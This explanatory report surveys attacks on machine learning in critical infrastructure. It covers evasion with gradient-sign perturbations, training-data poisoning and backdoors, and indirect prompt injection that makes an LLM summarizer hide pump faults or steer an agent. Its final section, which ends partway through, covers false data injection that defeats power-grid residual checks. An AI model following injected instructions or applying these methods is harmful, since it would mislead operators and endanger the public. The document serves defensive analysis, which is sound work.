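# Deceiving machine learning in critical infrastructure, and how such attacks could become destructive

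## Where machine learning is used in infrastructure and how it is deceived

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. The hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment in these systems are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office computing (IT) that handles email and invoices. Operators have been adding machine-learning models to OT for years. These models are programs whose rules are derived from data rather than written by an engineer. They may forecast demand, raise alarms, advise operators or, in some cases, help control equipment.

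An attacker who controls a model's inputs, training data or instructions can deceive it into producing a wrong output, even if the software runs exactly as its makers intended. What the attacker can achieve this way depends on where the model is used in the plant, so this section describes the plant first.

### A water tank and its controls

An invented example is a town's water tank, simpler than any real one. A pump fills it, the town draws water from it, and the operators want the water level to stay at about 3 metres. The tank overflows at 5 metres.

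The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of such a system as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, here the water level, and sends the reading to a controller, a programmable device near the tank. The controller compares the reading with a set point (3 metres) and uses a fixed algorithm to compute a command, which it sends to an actuator, here the pump motor. The sensor then measures the new level and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

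The controller's only information about the water comes from the sensor. If the sensor reports 2.5 metres when the tank holds 4, the controller keeps the pump running, which is the correct response to that reading. This failure does not require machine learning.

An operator, who may be many kilometres away, watches the level, the state of the pump and any alarms on a screen, and can change the set point from there. For equipment scattered over a region, a central control server collects readings from each site at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends them to the screen. The same readings go into an archive called the data historian. Engineers use it to review past events, and it is also the natural source of training data for a model.

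Hazardous processes also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants typically have full safety systems with their own sensors, logic and actuators. The small water tank may have only a float switch at 4.5 metres that cuts power to the pump. The switch takes no input from the level sensor, the controller or any model, so false data in any of them does not affect the overflow protection. Traditionally, engineers kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the controls. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the separation less complete.

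### What models do at each level

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to the corporate network at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It consists mainly of recommendations to operators, but it also has a table of AI uses at each Purdue level. The version below condenses that table and adds a column for the invented tank.

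| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations | The level gauge's readings |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state | A model inside the controller that flags a level out of keeping with the pump's activity |
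| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software and operators' screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | A warning that the pump motor draws unusual current |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data historians and systems that manage a whole site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | An estimate of when the pump's bearings will wear out; a suggested pumping schedule |
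| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Workflow optimisation, including language models and AI agents; joint analysis of OT and IT data, for example to detect threats | A language model that summarises maintenance reports for planners |

CISA describes these applications as "established and potential", so the table shows where models are or could be used, but not how many plants use them. Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

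At levels 2 and 3, the model gives alerts or advice, and a person decides what to do about them. If the model is deceived, that person gets a false warning, a bad suggestion or no warning at all. At level 1, however, the model runs on the same device as the control logic, and a model that balances load can change what the equipment does before anyone sees its output. The models in almost every row also depend on readings from level 0, either directly or through the historian, so false readings from one gauge can reach several models.

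### Training and use

The standard vocabulary for attacks on models comes from a NIST taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage.

In supervised training, the common method, developers supply examples labeled with the right answers. For the tank, these are thousands of hours of past readings, each labeled "normal" or "leak". A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. Once the model is deployed, operators give it new, unlabeled readings and it returns a prediction. Anomaly detectors usually train without labels. They learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when data depart from it, which suits plants with few recorded faults.

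Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goal: to make a model useless (a breach of availability), to make it give the outputs the attacker prefers (integrity), or to extract information from it (privacy). Deception is mostly an attack on integrity. The least capable attacker can influence only the inputs a model receives after training.

### Evasion, and a linear alarm

Evasion means deceiving a trained model with a specially chosen input, called an adversarial example. The best-known demonstrations involve cameras and image classifiers, but Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004.

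Write $x$ for the list of readings that the model receives, $f$ for the model and $y$ for the right answer. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every reading } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, the most by which any one reading may move. The attacker keeps it small so that nobody notices. To search for such a change methodically, the attacker turns the training procedure round. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss $L$ small; the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

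$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \ L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

An attacker might limit how many readings change instead of how much each one changes. This limit is often more natural for a plant, where an attacker may control only a few sensors.

The simplest model that shows the effect is a linear alarm. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and sounds when the total, the score, exceeds a threshold:

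$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Suppose the alarm has 100 inputs, each scaled so that one unit equals that sensor's ordinary spread, and each with a weight of 0.1 in absolute value (some positive, some negative). The threshold is 1.0, and a real leak produces a score of 1.3. The attacker wants silence. He lowers every reading with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every reading with a negative weight by 0.05, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The total shift is

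$$0.05 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

the score falls to 0.8, and the alarm stays quiet, although no reading has moved by more than a twentieth of its usual spread. With 4 inputs of the same weight the shift is $0.05 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The score falls to 1.28 and the alarm sounds.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of $n$ inputs can change by up to $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the score can move by up to $\varepsilon m n$. The possible shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

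Having more inputs does not by itself make a model easier to deceive. Its vulnerability depends on the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, relative to the distance between the score and the threshold. A model with only 4 inputs would probably give each of them more weight, and with weights of 2.5 its score would shift by the same 0.5. The score of a model that averages its inputs, with weights of $1/n$, shifts by 0.05 however many sensors it has.

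This objection doesn't apply to a comparison with random errors, though. If 100 sensors each err by 0.05 up or down at random, most of the errors cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. With 4 sensors, the typical random shift is 0.01, half of the attacker's 0.02. When the weights are all the same size, whatever that size is, the attacker's advantage over independent noise grows as the square root of the number of inputs. An engineer who finds an alarm steady under realistic sensor noise has therefore learned little about how it behaves when all the errors push the score in the same direction.

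Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression model, the simplest sort of learned linear classifier, told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. After they moved each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction set by the model's weights, the error rate was 99 per cent. These numbers do not carry over to a tank, because a quarter of the scale is a large change and an image of a digit has hundreds of pixels. But the test does show that changes aligned with a model's weights can make it fail almost completely, even if it looks accurate on ordinary data.

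### What the linear case leaves out

Most modern models are not linear. Their response to a change in one reading depends on all the others, so there is no fixed list of weights for the attacker to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues dealt with this by approximation. Near any given input a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one, and its local weights are the gradient of the loss, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input changes. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign gives

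$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

On the digit images, this single step caused one neural network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered examples, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training the network on randomly perturbed images hardly helped (the error rate was 86 or 90 per cent, depending on the noise), which fits the arithmetic above. Training it on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent. The paper also points out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists such changes, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

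Researchers still dispute whether near-linearity causes adversarial examples. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". In 2021, *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* listed it as one of several competing explanations. Another is that adversarial examples lie in pockets of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. A third is that models rely on features that do predict the answer but that a small change can flip. In the tank, a faint ripple in the pump's current might really accompany leaks, so a model that uses the ripple would be more accurate but also easier to fool. If that account is right, some of the weakness comes from the same features that make the model accurate, and better data of the same kind will not remove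 it.

For infrastructure, the more important omissions are physical. Readings in a plant constrain one another. If a tank has a floor of 100 square metres, each cubic metre of net inflow must raise the level by 1 centimetre. If an attacker changes the level reading but not the flow readings, they no longer match, and a simple check would catch the change. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in computer security, where researchers found that methods built for images produced impossible inputs when applied to network traffic. The attacker therefore can't make every change within $\varepsilon$, and the achievable shift may be well below 0.5.

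Access matters as much. An attacker who has a digital image can change every pixel, but a plant's 100 readings come from many devices. An attacker who controls 10 of the readings shifts the score by only $0.05 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and the leak alarm still sounds. An attacker who controls the single server through which all 100 readings pass can shift the score by the full 0.5.

The example also covers only a single moment. In a running plant, the controller or operator acts on the readings, the water moves, and the next readings must fit what happened before. To hide a leak for an hour, the attacker has to keep producing a consistent false history while the real state of the tank drifts further from it.

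### What the attacker knows, and transfer

The attacker had to know the sign of every weight to silence the linear alarm, so this was a white-box attack, which is made with full knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's insides and works from its outputs or from a similar model. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the type of model but not its weights.

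One black-box method is trial and error. The attacker submits inputs, observes the model's scores or only its final decisions, and infers how to change the next input. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to anyone. That judgement is fair for a model that a company offers over the internet. It fits the tank less well, because every query there requires altering live readings, and a run of odd alarms would bring somebody to look.

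The other method relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that deceives one model to deceive another. The attacker trains a substitute model, develops a white-box attack on it and uses the resulting input against the real target. The linear alarm shows why this can succeed. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real alarm's on 90 of the 100 inputs. Then 90 changes lower the score and 10 raise it, for a net reduction of $0.05 \times 0.1 \times (90 - 10) = 0.4$. The score drops from 1.3 to 0.9, which is still enough to deceive the alarm. On the linear account, such agreement is expected because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

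Adversarial examples made for one network fool another only part of the time. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for their ordinary network on a network trained on adversarial examples, the error rate was 19.6 per cent. In the opposite direction, it was 40.9 per cent. To build a substitute for a plant's alarm, an attacker also needs data that resemble the plant's own, which are much harder to get than pictures of digits.

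### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning attacks happen during training. The attacker corrupts the training data to make the model learn what they want, or tampers with the model's parameters directly (model poisoning in the taxonomy). For example, an anomaly detector might treat any tank level within its training range, 2.5 to 3.5 metres, as normal. If an attacker adds false records of uneventful nights at 4.2 metres to the historian before the next training run, the new detector won't raise an alarm at levels up to 4.2 metres, and the attacker doesn't need to falsify anything on the day of the attack.

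Data poisoning is a practical concern for industrial plants. Equipment wears and processes change, so a detector slowly goes out of date, and operators often retrain it on recent operating data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker uses these updates to feed the detector signals that resemble those of corrupted sensors, so that it classifies a later attack as normal. They distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which routine accuracy checks usually reveal, from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few chosen cases and is much harder to defend against.

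A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers first demonstrated one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it later assigned any image with the patch to that class. In the tank, the trigger might be an unusual but harmless pattern in the readings that a leak detector has been trained to classify as normal. The model will pass tests on ordinary data, because those data do not contain the trigger. The attacker needs access to both the training and the live input. A supplier who trains the model for the operator, or somebody who has compromised that supplier, already has access to the training.

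### Prompt injection

Language models have another weakness, unrelated to small numerical changes, because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The taxonomy calls this form indirect to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the hostile instructions.

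The attacker here only needs to put text where the model will read it, without a gradient, a substitute model or access to the training. In the tank example, a contractor's report among the maintenance documents could contain a sentence telling the model to leave the pump's faults out of its summary. The person who asked for the summary would see a fluent but incomplete answer. If the language model is part of an agent, a program that can call other software and act on the results, the hidden sentence can cause an action as well as a false statement. The damage then depends on what the operators have allowed the agent to do.

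## The argument that deployment raises the stakes

Researchers found most of these weaknesses in laboratories, where a wrong output harms nobody. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University, argued that they become a security problem as organisations hand real work to models. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Organisations are giving models functions in which an error has physical effects.
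2. Attackers can deceive models, sometimes without entering the victim's network.
3. The weakness is hard to patch.
4. Attackers have often exploited flaws in computer systems for destructive ends, and they will probably exploit this one too.

He concludes that anyone who adopts machine learning accepts new vulnerabilities, above all in national security but also in critical infrastructure, and has to judge in each case whether the benefits are worth it.

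Lohn's example of a physical effect comes from 2019, when the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars. Two targeted machine-learning components, and one of those made a moving car veer. The primer names critical infrastructure among the fields at risk but does not list the models used in power stations or waterworks, so the premise about physical functions needs evidence from other sources.

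Lohn points out that neither evasion nor poisoning requires breaking into the target itself. An attacker might steal the model from the company that designed it, or alter public data that developers use as a starting point. The attacker might also set a false precedent by distributing harmless code that resembles planned malware until an antivirus program that uses machine learning treats such code as safe. How far this applies to infrastructure depends on where the readings come from. A camera beside a railway line films a public place, and a demand forecast may take its weather data from an outside service. But a pressure gauge inside a waterworks sends its readings over the plant's own network, and falsifying them normally requires access to that network or physical access to the gauge.

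Lohn showed how little work the deception itself takes by altering a photograph of a university building that an image classifier had labeled a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. The classifier then labeled the altered photograph a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. But Lohn had an exact copy of the model and could change every pixel. He grants that the difficulty of getting such an input to the victim, and of making it cause the intended outcome, varies from case to case. In a plant, those two steps would probably take most of the work.

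An ordinary software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, which the maker can correct and send to customers. A model's weakness arises from all its weights together, so there are no particular lines to correct. Lohn compares it to a flaw in hardware. Retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it, and a defence built for one kind of change may not stop another. For example, a classifier hardened against attackers who limit the average change per pixel can still fail against attackers who limit the largest change.

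His appeal to history is less rigorous, because he generalizes from ordinary software and says "often" without giving a rate. Some attackers have targeted industrial equipment, but an attacker with an easier way to cause the same damage has no reason to attack the model.

### A vulnerable part in a safe system

Lohn does not ask for a ban. He notes that other software has flaws too, and that some models, such as those that recommend films, are hardly worth attacking. He also accepts that models with few inputs, including many industrial ones, often resist evasion better.

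His more important concession is that a system with a vulnerable component is not necessarily vulnerable itself. A well-known attack uses a sticker to make a car's vision model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The attack is destructive only if the car then drives into a busy junction. But the car may also detect crossing traffic by laser, have a map on which junctions usually have stop signs, or notice that the cars around it are slowing down. If any of these makes it brake, the misread sign does little harm. Lohn therefore expects robustness to come more from the design of the whole system, with redundant components and people who can intervene, than from better models.

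He adds that attackers can compromise several components at once or find a single point of failure. Redundant checks help only to the extent that they use different information. If four checks in a plant all read from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can deceive all four.

After this concession, the argument shows only that the danger of putting a model into infrastructure depends on what stands between the model's output and the equipment.

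### The risk as a product

A simple product makes that dependence explicit. Write $R$ for the expected loss per year and $H$ for the harm that follows if a wrong output takes effect:

$$R = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{deception} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{deception}) \times H.$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Lohn's appeal to history concerns the chance of an attempt, his premises about access and patching mainly concern the chance of deception, and the premise about physical functions concerns the remaining probabilities.

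Suppose a model calculates pump speeds for a town's water network. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The chance of a serious attempt to deceive the model is 1 per cent a year, and half of all attempts succeed. Running the pumps at the wrong speed bursts a water main, which costs 1 million dollars. In one design, the model suggests a speed to an operator, who compares it with the pressure on his screen and follows a bad suggestion one time in ten. In another design, the model's output goes straight to the pumps.

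| Arrangement | Attempt | Deception | Acted on | Harm (dollars) | Expected loss per year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises, operator checks | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Model advises, operator nearly always agrees | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 4,500 |
| Model acts directly | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Model acts directly, with a relief valve on the main | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 100,000 | 500 |

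Giving the model direct control of the pumps multiplies the expected loss by ten. To offset that by improving the model alone, engineers would have to cut the chance of deception from 0.5 to 0.05, and if Lohn is right about patching, they have no dependable way to do so. A simpler solution is a mechanical relief valve, which opens at a set pressure without input from the model and, in this example, prevents nine bursts in ten.

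Limiting a model to advising operators does not guarantee much safety by itself. An operator who has seen a thousand good suggestions may stop checking them, and if he accepts nine out of ten bad ones, the loss is almost as large as if the model had direct control.

The chance of an attempt is the least certain number. If it is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, every figure in the last column shrinks by a factor of 100. The risk might then be too small to deserve attention, but the ratios between the designs stay the same, so an engineer can compare them without knowing much about the attacker.

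In reality the factors also influence one another. A model that runs the pumps is a more attractive target than one that writes suggestions, and perhaps nobody is watching when its command takes effect. If authority doubles both the chance of an attempt and the harm, the loss becomes

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 20{,}000 \text{ dollars},$$

or forty times the figure for the model whose suggestions an operator checks.

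Alarms don't fit the table well. A deceived anomaly detector raises no alarm, so people do nothing. The probability that they "act on" the wrong output is therefore close to 1, even though the detector controls no equipment. But a missing alarm does harm only when something else is going wrong, such as a leak or a second attack, so the product must also include the probability of that event.

### Where models are at work

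Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the electricity sector uses many machine learning models but gives them little direct authority. One of the more specific accounts is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. By August 2025, ERCOT had deployed two learned forecasting tools, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible loads (big sites that can vary how much power they draw). The forecasts reach from two hours to a week ahead and are updated every hour. Staff read them on an internal web platform and use them to find and analyse problems in the market. An attack that deceived the tools would mislead staff, but the tools themselves don't switch any equipment.

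The main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of model, so an attacker would have to move the average rather than deceive a single model. Because all seven learn the same task, an input that misleads one may well mislead others, and the average protects less than it would if the models were independent.

ERCOT was still developing another tool, which looks for anomalies in market prices. It wanted the tool because most price anomalies came from erroneous data fed into the program that dispatches power stations, and the existing check, which uses fixed rules, could miss some errors for more than six months. These errors were not attacks and did not depend on machine learning, but they show that wrong inputs can change the results of an automated process and stay hidden for months.

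Other grid operators describe similar work. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, reported on its experiments in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and judged that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Balkan Green Energy News' *AI and energy* reports that the Belgian grid operator Elia has developed a tool that cuts the error in forecasts of system imbalance, the gap between supply and demand, by 41 per cent. The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan* lists forecasting, asset performance and system planning as current uses of AI in the British electricity system.

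Forecasts can affect how much room for error a grid has. If an operator trusts a better imbalance forecast enough to hold less generation in reserve, the grid has less backup when a forecast is false. The same applies to power lines. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* that AI could unlock up to 175 gigawatts of extra transmission capacity in existing lines if it is widely adopted. It also puts possible savings in power plant operation and maintenance at up to 110 billion dollars a year by 2035. Both projections assume that companies overcome many of today's barriers. Getting extra capacity from an existing line presumably means relying on a model's estimate to run it closer to its physical limit. In the product above, $H$ then rises even if the model never sends a command.

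Driver assistance is still the clearest case of a model directly controlling physical equipment. When such a system steers, as in Tencent's demonstration, the model's output moves the vehicle, and the driver can only correct it afterwards. This evidence concerns a consumer product and does not show what railways, ports or traffic control centres have delegated to models.

### Proposals for more authority

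Several proposals would bring models closer to the controls. ERCOT lists possible uses of large language models, though it calls its assessments preliminary. One model would read live grid data in an emergency and recommend measures such as load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The UK government suggests training a model on data from real grid operations to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". Global Transmission's *AI transforming grids* predicts that AI in control rooms will start with routine reports and network analysis and will support live decisions only in the longer term.

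Research goes further, applying machine learning to load shedding, which controls equipment directly. When a breaker opens, a district loses power. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that helps decide which customers to disconnect. It is designed for attacks in which an intruder destabilizes the whole grid by linking unrelated parts of it through artificial feedback. Traditional schemes choose the customers to disconnect in advance. In a simulation of a standard 14-node test grid, disconnecting the same load stopped one such attack and made another worse, which is a good reason to want a more adaptive method.

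Their classifier takes ten seconds of grid data and a candidate load, and predicts whether disconnecting that load will restore stability. They report an overall F1-score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The F1-score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. When the classifier predicted that a disconnection would restore stability, it was right 95 per cent of the time, and it found 68 per cent of the disconnections that would have worked. The researchers deliberately made it cautious, because wrongly predicting stability is far more dangerous than missing a disconnection that would have worked.

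This is a proof of concept. All the data came from one simulator with generic generator models, and Tackett and colleagues warn that their method of labeling examples would likely fail on noisy data. They also assume that the attacker already controls at least two points in the grid, so the classifier would take its readings from a network that somebody is already interfering with.

The list of recommended disconnections goes to an "operator-type entity", which may be a person or another algorithm. The product treats the two cases as different risks, although the classifier is the same. Protection schemes in power grids already disconnect customers automatically under fixed rules, so a model that replaced those rules would be able to cut off a district without anyone having to decide separately to allow it.

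Grid operators seem aware of this. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, asked the European Commission for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators "rather than displacing oversight", and for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms. This suggests that it expects such tools to be used. Eurelectric (2025), which represents the European electricity industry, asked the Commission to limit the legal category of "high-risk" AI to systems that directly affect safety components, leaving out "supportive or peripheral" algorithms. The pump example gives this proposal some support, since the adviser whose advice was checked carried a tenth of the risk. It also shows the difficulty, because an algorithm classed as supportive effectively makes the decisions if everybody follows its advice.

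### What the adoption figures count

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how far adoption has gone. In an S&P Global survey of energy and utility companies, 35 per cent of respondents said generative AI was "fully integrated" across their organisation. For agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, the figure was 27 per cent, and the companies expected it to reach 38 per cent within 12 months. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) found deployment in the energy industry slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The companies the IEA surveyed blamed a lack of digital skills, scattered data, weak policy support and cybersecurity worries.

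Both findings could be true. S&P Global counted companies that say they have integrated a technology, and a company can integrate a chatbot into its correspondence and legal department without using it in a substation. Pattern recognition, probably the category closest to forecasts and alarms in a plant, had the lowest share of full integration in that survey, at 23 per cent. This suggests that a good part of the reported adoption is office work, though the figures don't prove it.

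ERCOT also describes its adoption of machine learning as slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust outputs they can't explain. It reports that few of its staff have training in machine learning, much of its data is incomplete or hard to reach, and American reliability rules limit its use of cloud computing. It also notes that data nobody considered sensitive may need stronger protection once a model uses it for critical operational decisions. An old weather archive or meter database becomes a new target for attackers because it now influences what operators do, even if the company has installed no new equipment.

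The headline figures do not show how many models only inform, how many recommend, and how many can send a command without a person's approval. Enlit, a trade outlet, reports that utilities told the IEA they use AI in real-time operation, maintenance and grid development. The specific uses include forecasting, so the term "real-time operation" does not establish whether a person or the model acts on the output. CISA's table of AI uses by plant level has no counts either.

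European regulators have only begun to collect such information. In December 2025 the European Commission's research centre published what Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) call a first overview of how the companies that run local electricity networks are implementing the EU's AI Act. In the United States, engineers have started to catalogue the dangers, and Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* to adversarial attacks on machine learning in energy systems. However, a catalogue of possible attacks doesn't show how many systems are exposed.

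The gaps in the data are wider outside electricity. The IEA's figures cover energy companies, and S&P Global's survey includes water companies at most under the general heading of utilities. Neither covers transport operators. A railway that uses a learned model to schedule track repairs would present very different risks from one that lets a model set signals, and these surveys don't show how common either arrangement is.

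## False measurements in the power grid

Control-centre staff rely on a computer to estimate the condition of a power grid, because they cannot observe the whole grid directly. Meters at substations send in readings, each slightly wrong, and the computer works out which condition of the network fits them best, a calculation engineers call state estimation. Contingency analysis uses the results to check whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a power station. The results also influence market prices and operators' decisions, so an attacker who falsifies the estimate can distort several processes at once.

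State estimation does not require machine learning. Researchers later proposed machine-learning detectors to protect it, and then found ways to deceive those detectors.

### How the control centre infers the state

A grid consists of lines that meet at nodes, which engineers call buses. In the simplest model the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus except a reference bus. An angle expresses how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of the voltage at the reference. Power flows from the larger angle to the smaller, roughly in proportion to the difference. Write $x$ for the $n$ unknown angles and $z$ for the $m$ readings. Then

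$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $e$ stands for the meters' errors and $H$ is a table of fixed numbers that depends on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties.

There are many more readings than angles. In the standard 118-bus test grid, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set it up, 490 readings serve to find 117 angles. The computer chooses the angles that minimise the squared differences between the actual readings and those the angles imply, and it gives more weight to accurate meters through a matrix $W$:

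$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z.$$

The surplus readings also let the software check for errors. It computes the residual, $r = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, which measures how far the readings are from those the best estimate predicts. If the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software searches for bad readings. Operators set $\tau$ according to the false alarm rate they can accept.

In an abstract example, three readings measure angle 1, angle 2 and the difference between them. The readings are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which agree exactly, so the residual is zero.

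Now an attacker raises only the first reading, to 0.4. The first reading minus the second is 0.3, but the third reading is still 0.2. With equal weights, least squares spreads this discrepancy of 0.1 evenly over the three readings. The estimated angles become 0.367 and 0.133, and each reading misses its fitted value by 0.033. The residual is $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.058, so with a threshold of 0.05 the software raises an alarm.

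If the attacker also raises the third reading by 0.1, all three agree again. The estimate is 0.4 and 0.1 and the residual is zero, so the control centre has no sign that its value for angle 1 is wrong.

### Why the residual test cannot catch every falsification

This works on a grid of any size. Engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that mask one another, but Liu and colleagues noticed that all of these methods assumed bad readings enlarge the residual, and they showed how to construct bad readings that do not.

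Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes $a$ to the readings and chooses it so that $a = Hc$, where $c$ is any list of errors in the angles. The new estimate is

$$(H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

because the matrices in front of $c$ cancel. The new residual is

$$\lVert z + a - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} + (a - Hc) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert.$$

The residual is the same as before the attack, including the part caused by ordinary meter errors. If the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is, so a lower threshold does not help. In the small example, $c$ is $(0.1, 0)$ and $a$ is $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$. This is the strictest form of false data injection, in which the control centre's estimate of the grid's state is wrong and its consistency check does not detect the error.

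### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker must know $H$ and control every reading that $a$ changes. The second condition is easier to meet if the attacker can choose which meters to compromise.

Liu and colleagues needed to alter only 4 meters of their choice to introduce some undetected error in each of their five test grids, which ranged from 9 to 300 buses. Most buses connect to only a few others, so changing the angle at one bus affects few readings. In most cases, an attacker needed 10 meters or fewer to put a chosen error into one chosen angle. Doing so for ten angles in the 300-bus grid took between 55 and 140 of its 1,122 meters.

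An attacker limited to the meters within reach is less likely to succeed. With a random 30 per cent of the meters, an undetectable falsification existed about 60 per cent of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10 per cent of the time in the 118-bus grid. Success is certain only with at least $m - n + 1$ meters, which means any two of the three readings in the small example and any 374 of the 490 in the 118-bus grid.

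Power companies generally keep $H$ confidential, but Liu and colleagues thought it careless to assume that no attacker could obtain it. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021) later considered an attacker who starts without a map of the network and has to learn it. On a simulated 14-bus grid, with a bias of about 15 per cent in one angle, roughly 80 per cent of the falsifications stayed below the alarm limit. The attacker could also estimate the control centre's residual and hold back whenever an alarm seemed likely, which kept the residual within the limit. Waiting for safe moments gives the attacker less control over timing, which may matter a great deal to somebody who wants to cause damage.

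The proof also assumes the linear model, which engineers call the DC model. Real power flows are nonlinear, so $Hx$ becomes a function $h(x)$ and the undetectable change becomes

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x}).$$

The formula now includes the current estimate $\hat{x}$, so the attacker must also know the present state of the grid and recalculate $a$ as it changes. In the linear case, the same $a$ keeps working when the state changes. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) treats calculating readings that match the false state as the main obstacle. It divides the grid into an attacked and an unattacked zone and works through the method on the 118-bus grid. The nonlinearity makes the attack more demanding, but the residual test is still not a reliable defence.

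### Learned detectors and the limits of image methods

A false state can be consistent and still be unusual. Suppose angle 1 has stayed between 0.25 and 0.35 at this hour nearly every day for the past year. A value of 0.4 passes the residual test, but a model trained on past readings could flag it. Real detectors use patterns across hundreds of readings rather than a range for one angle.

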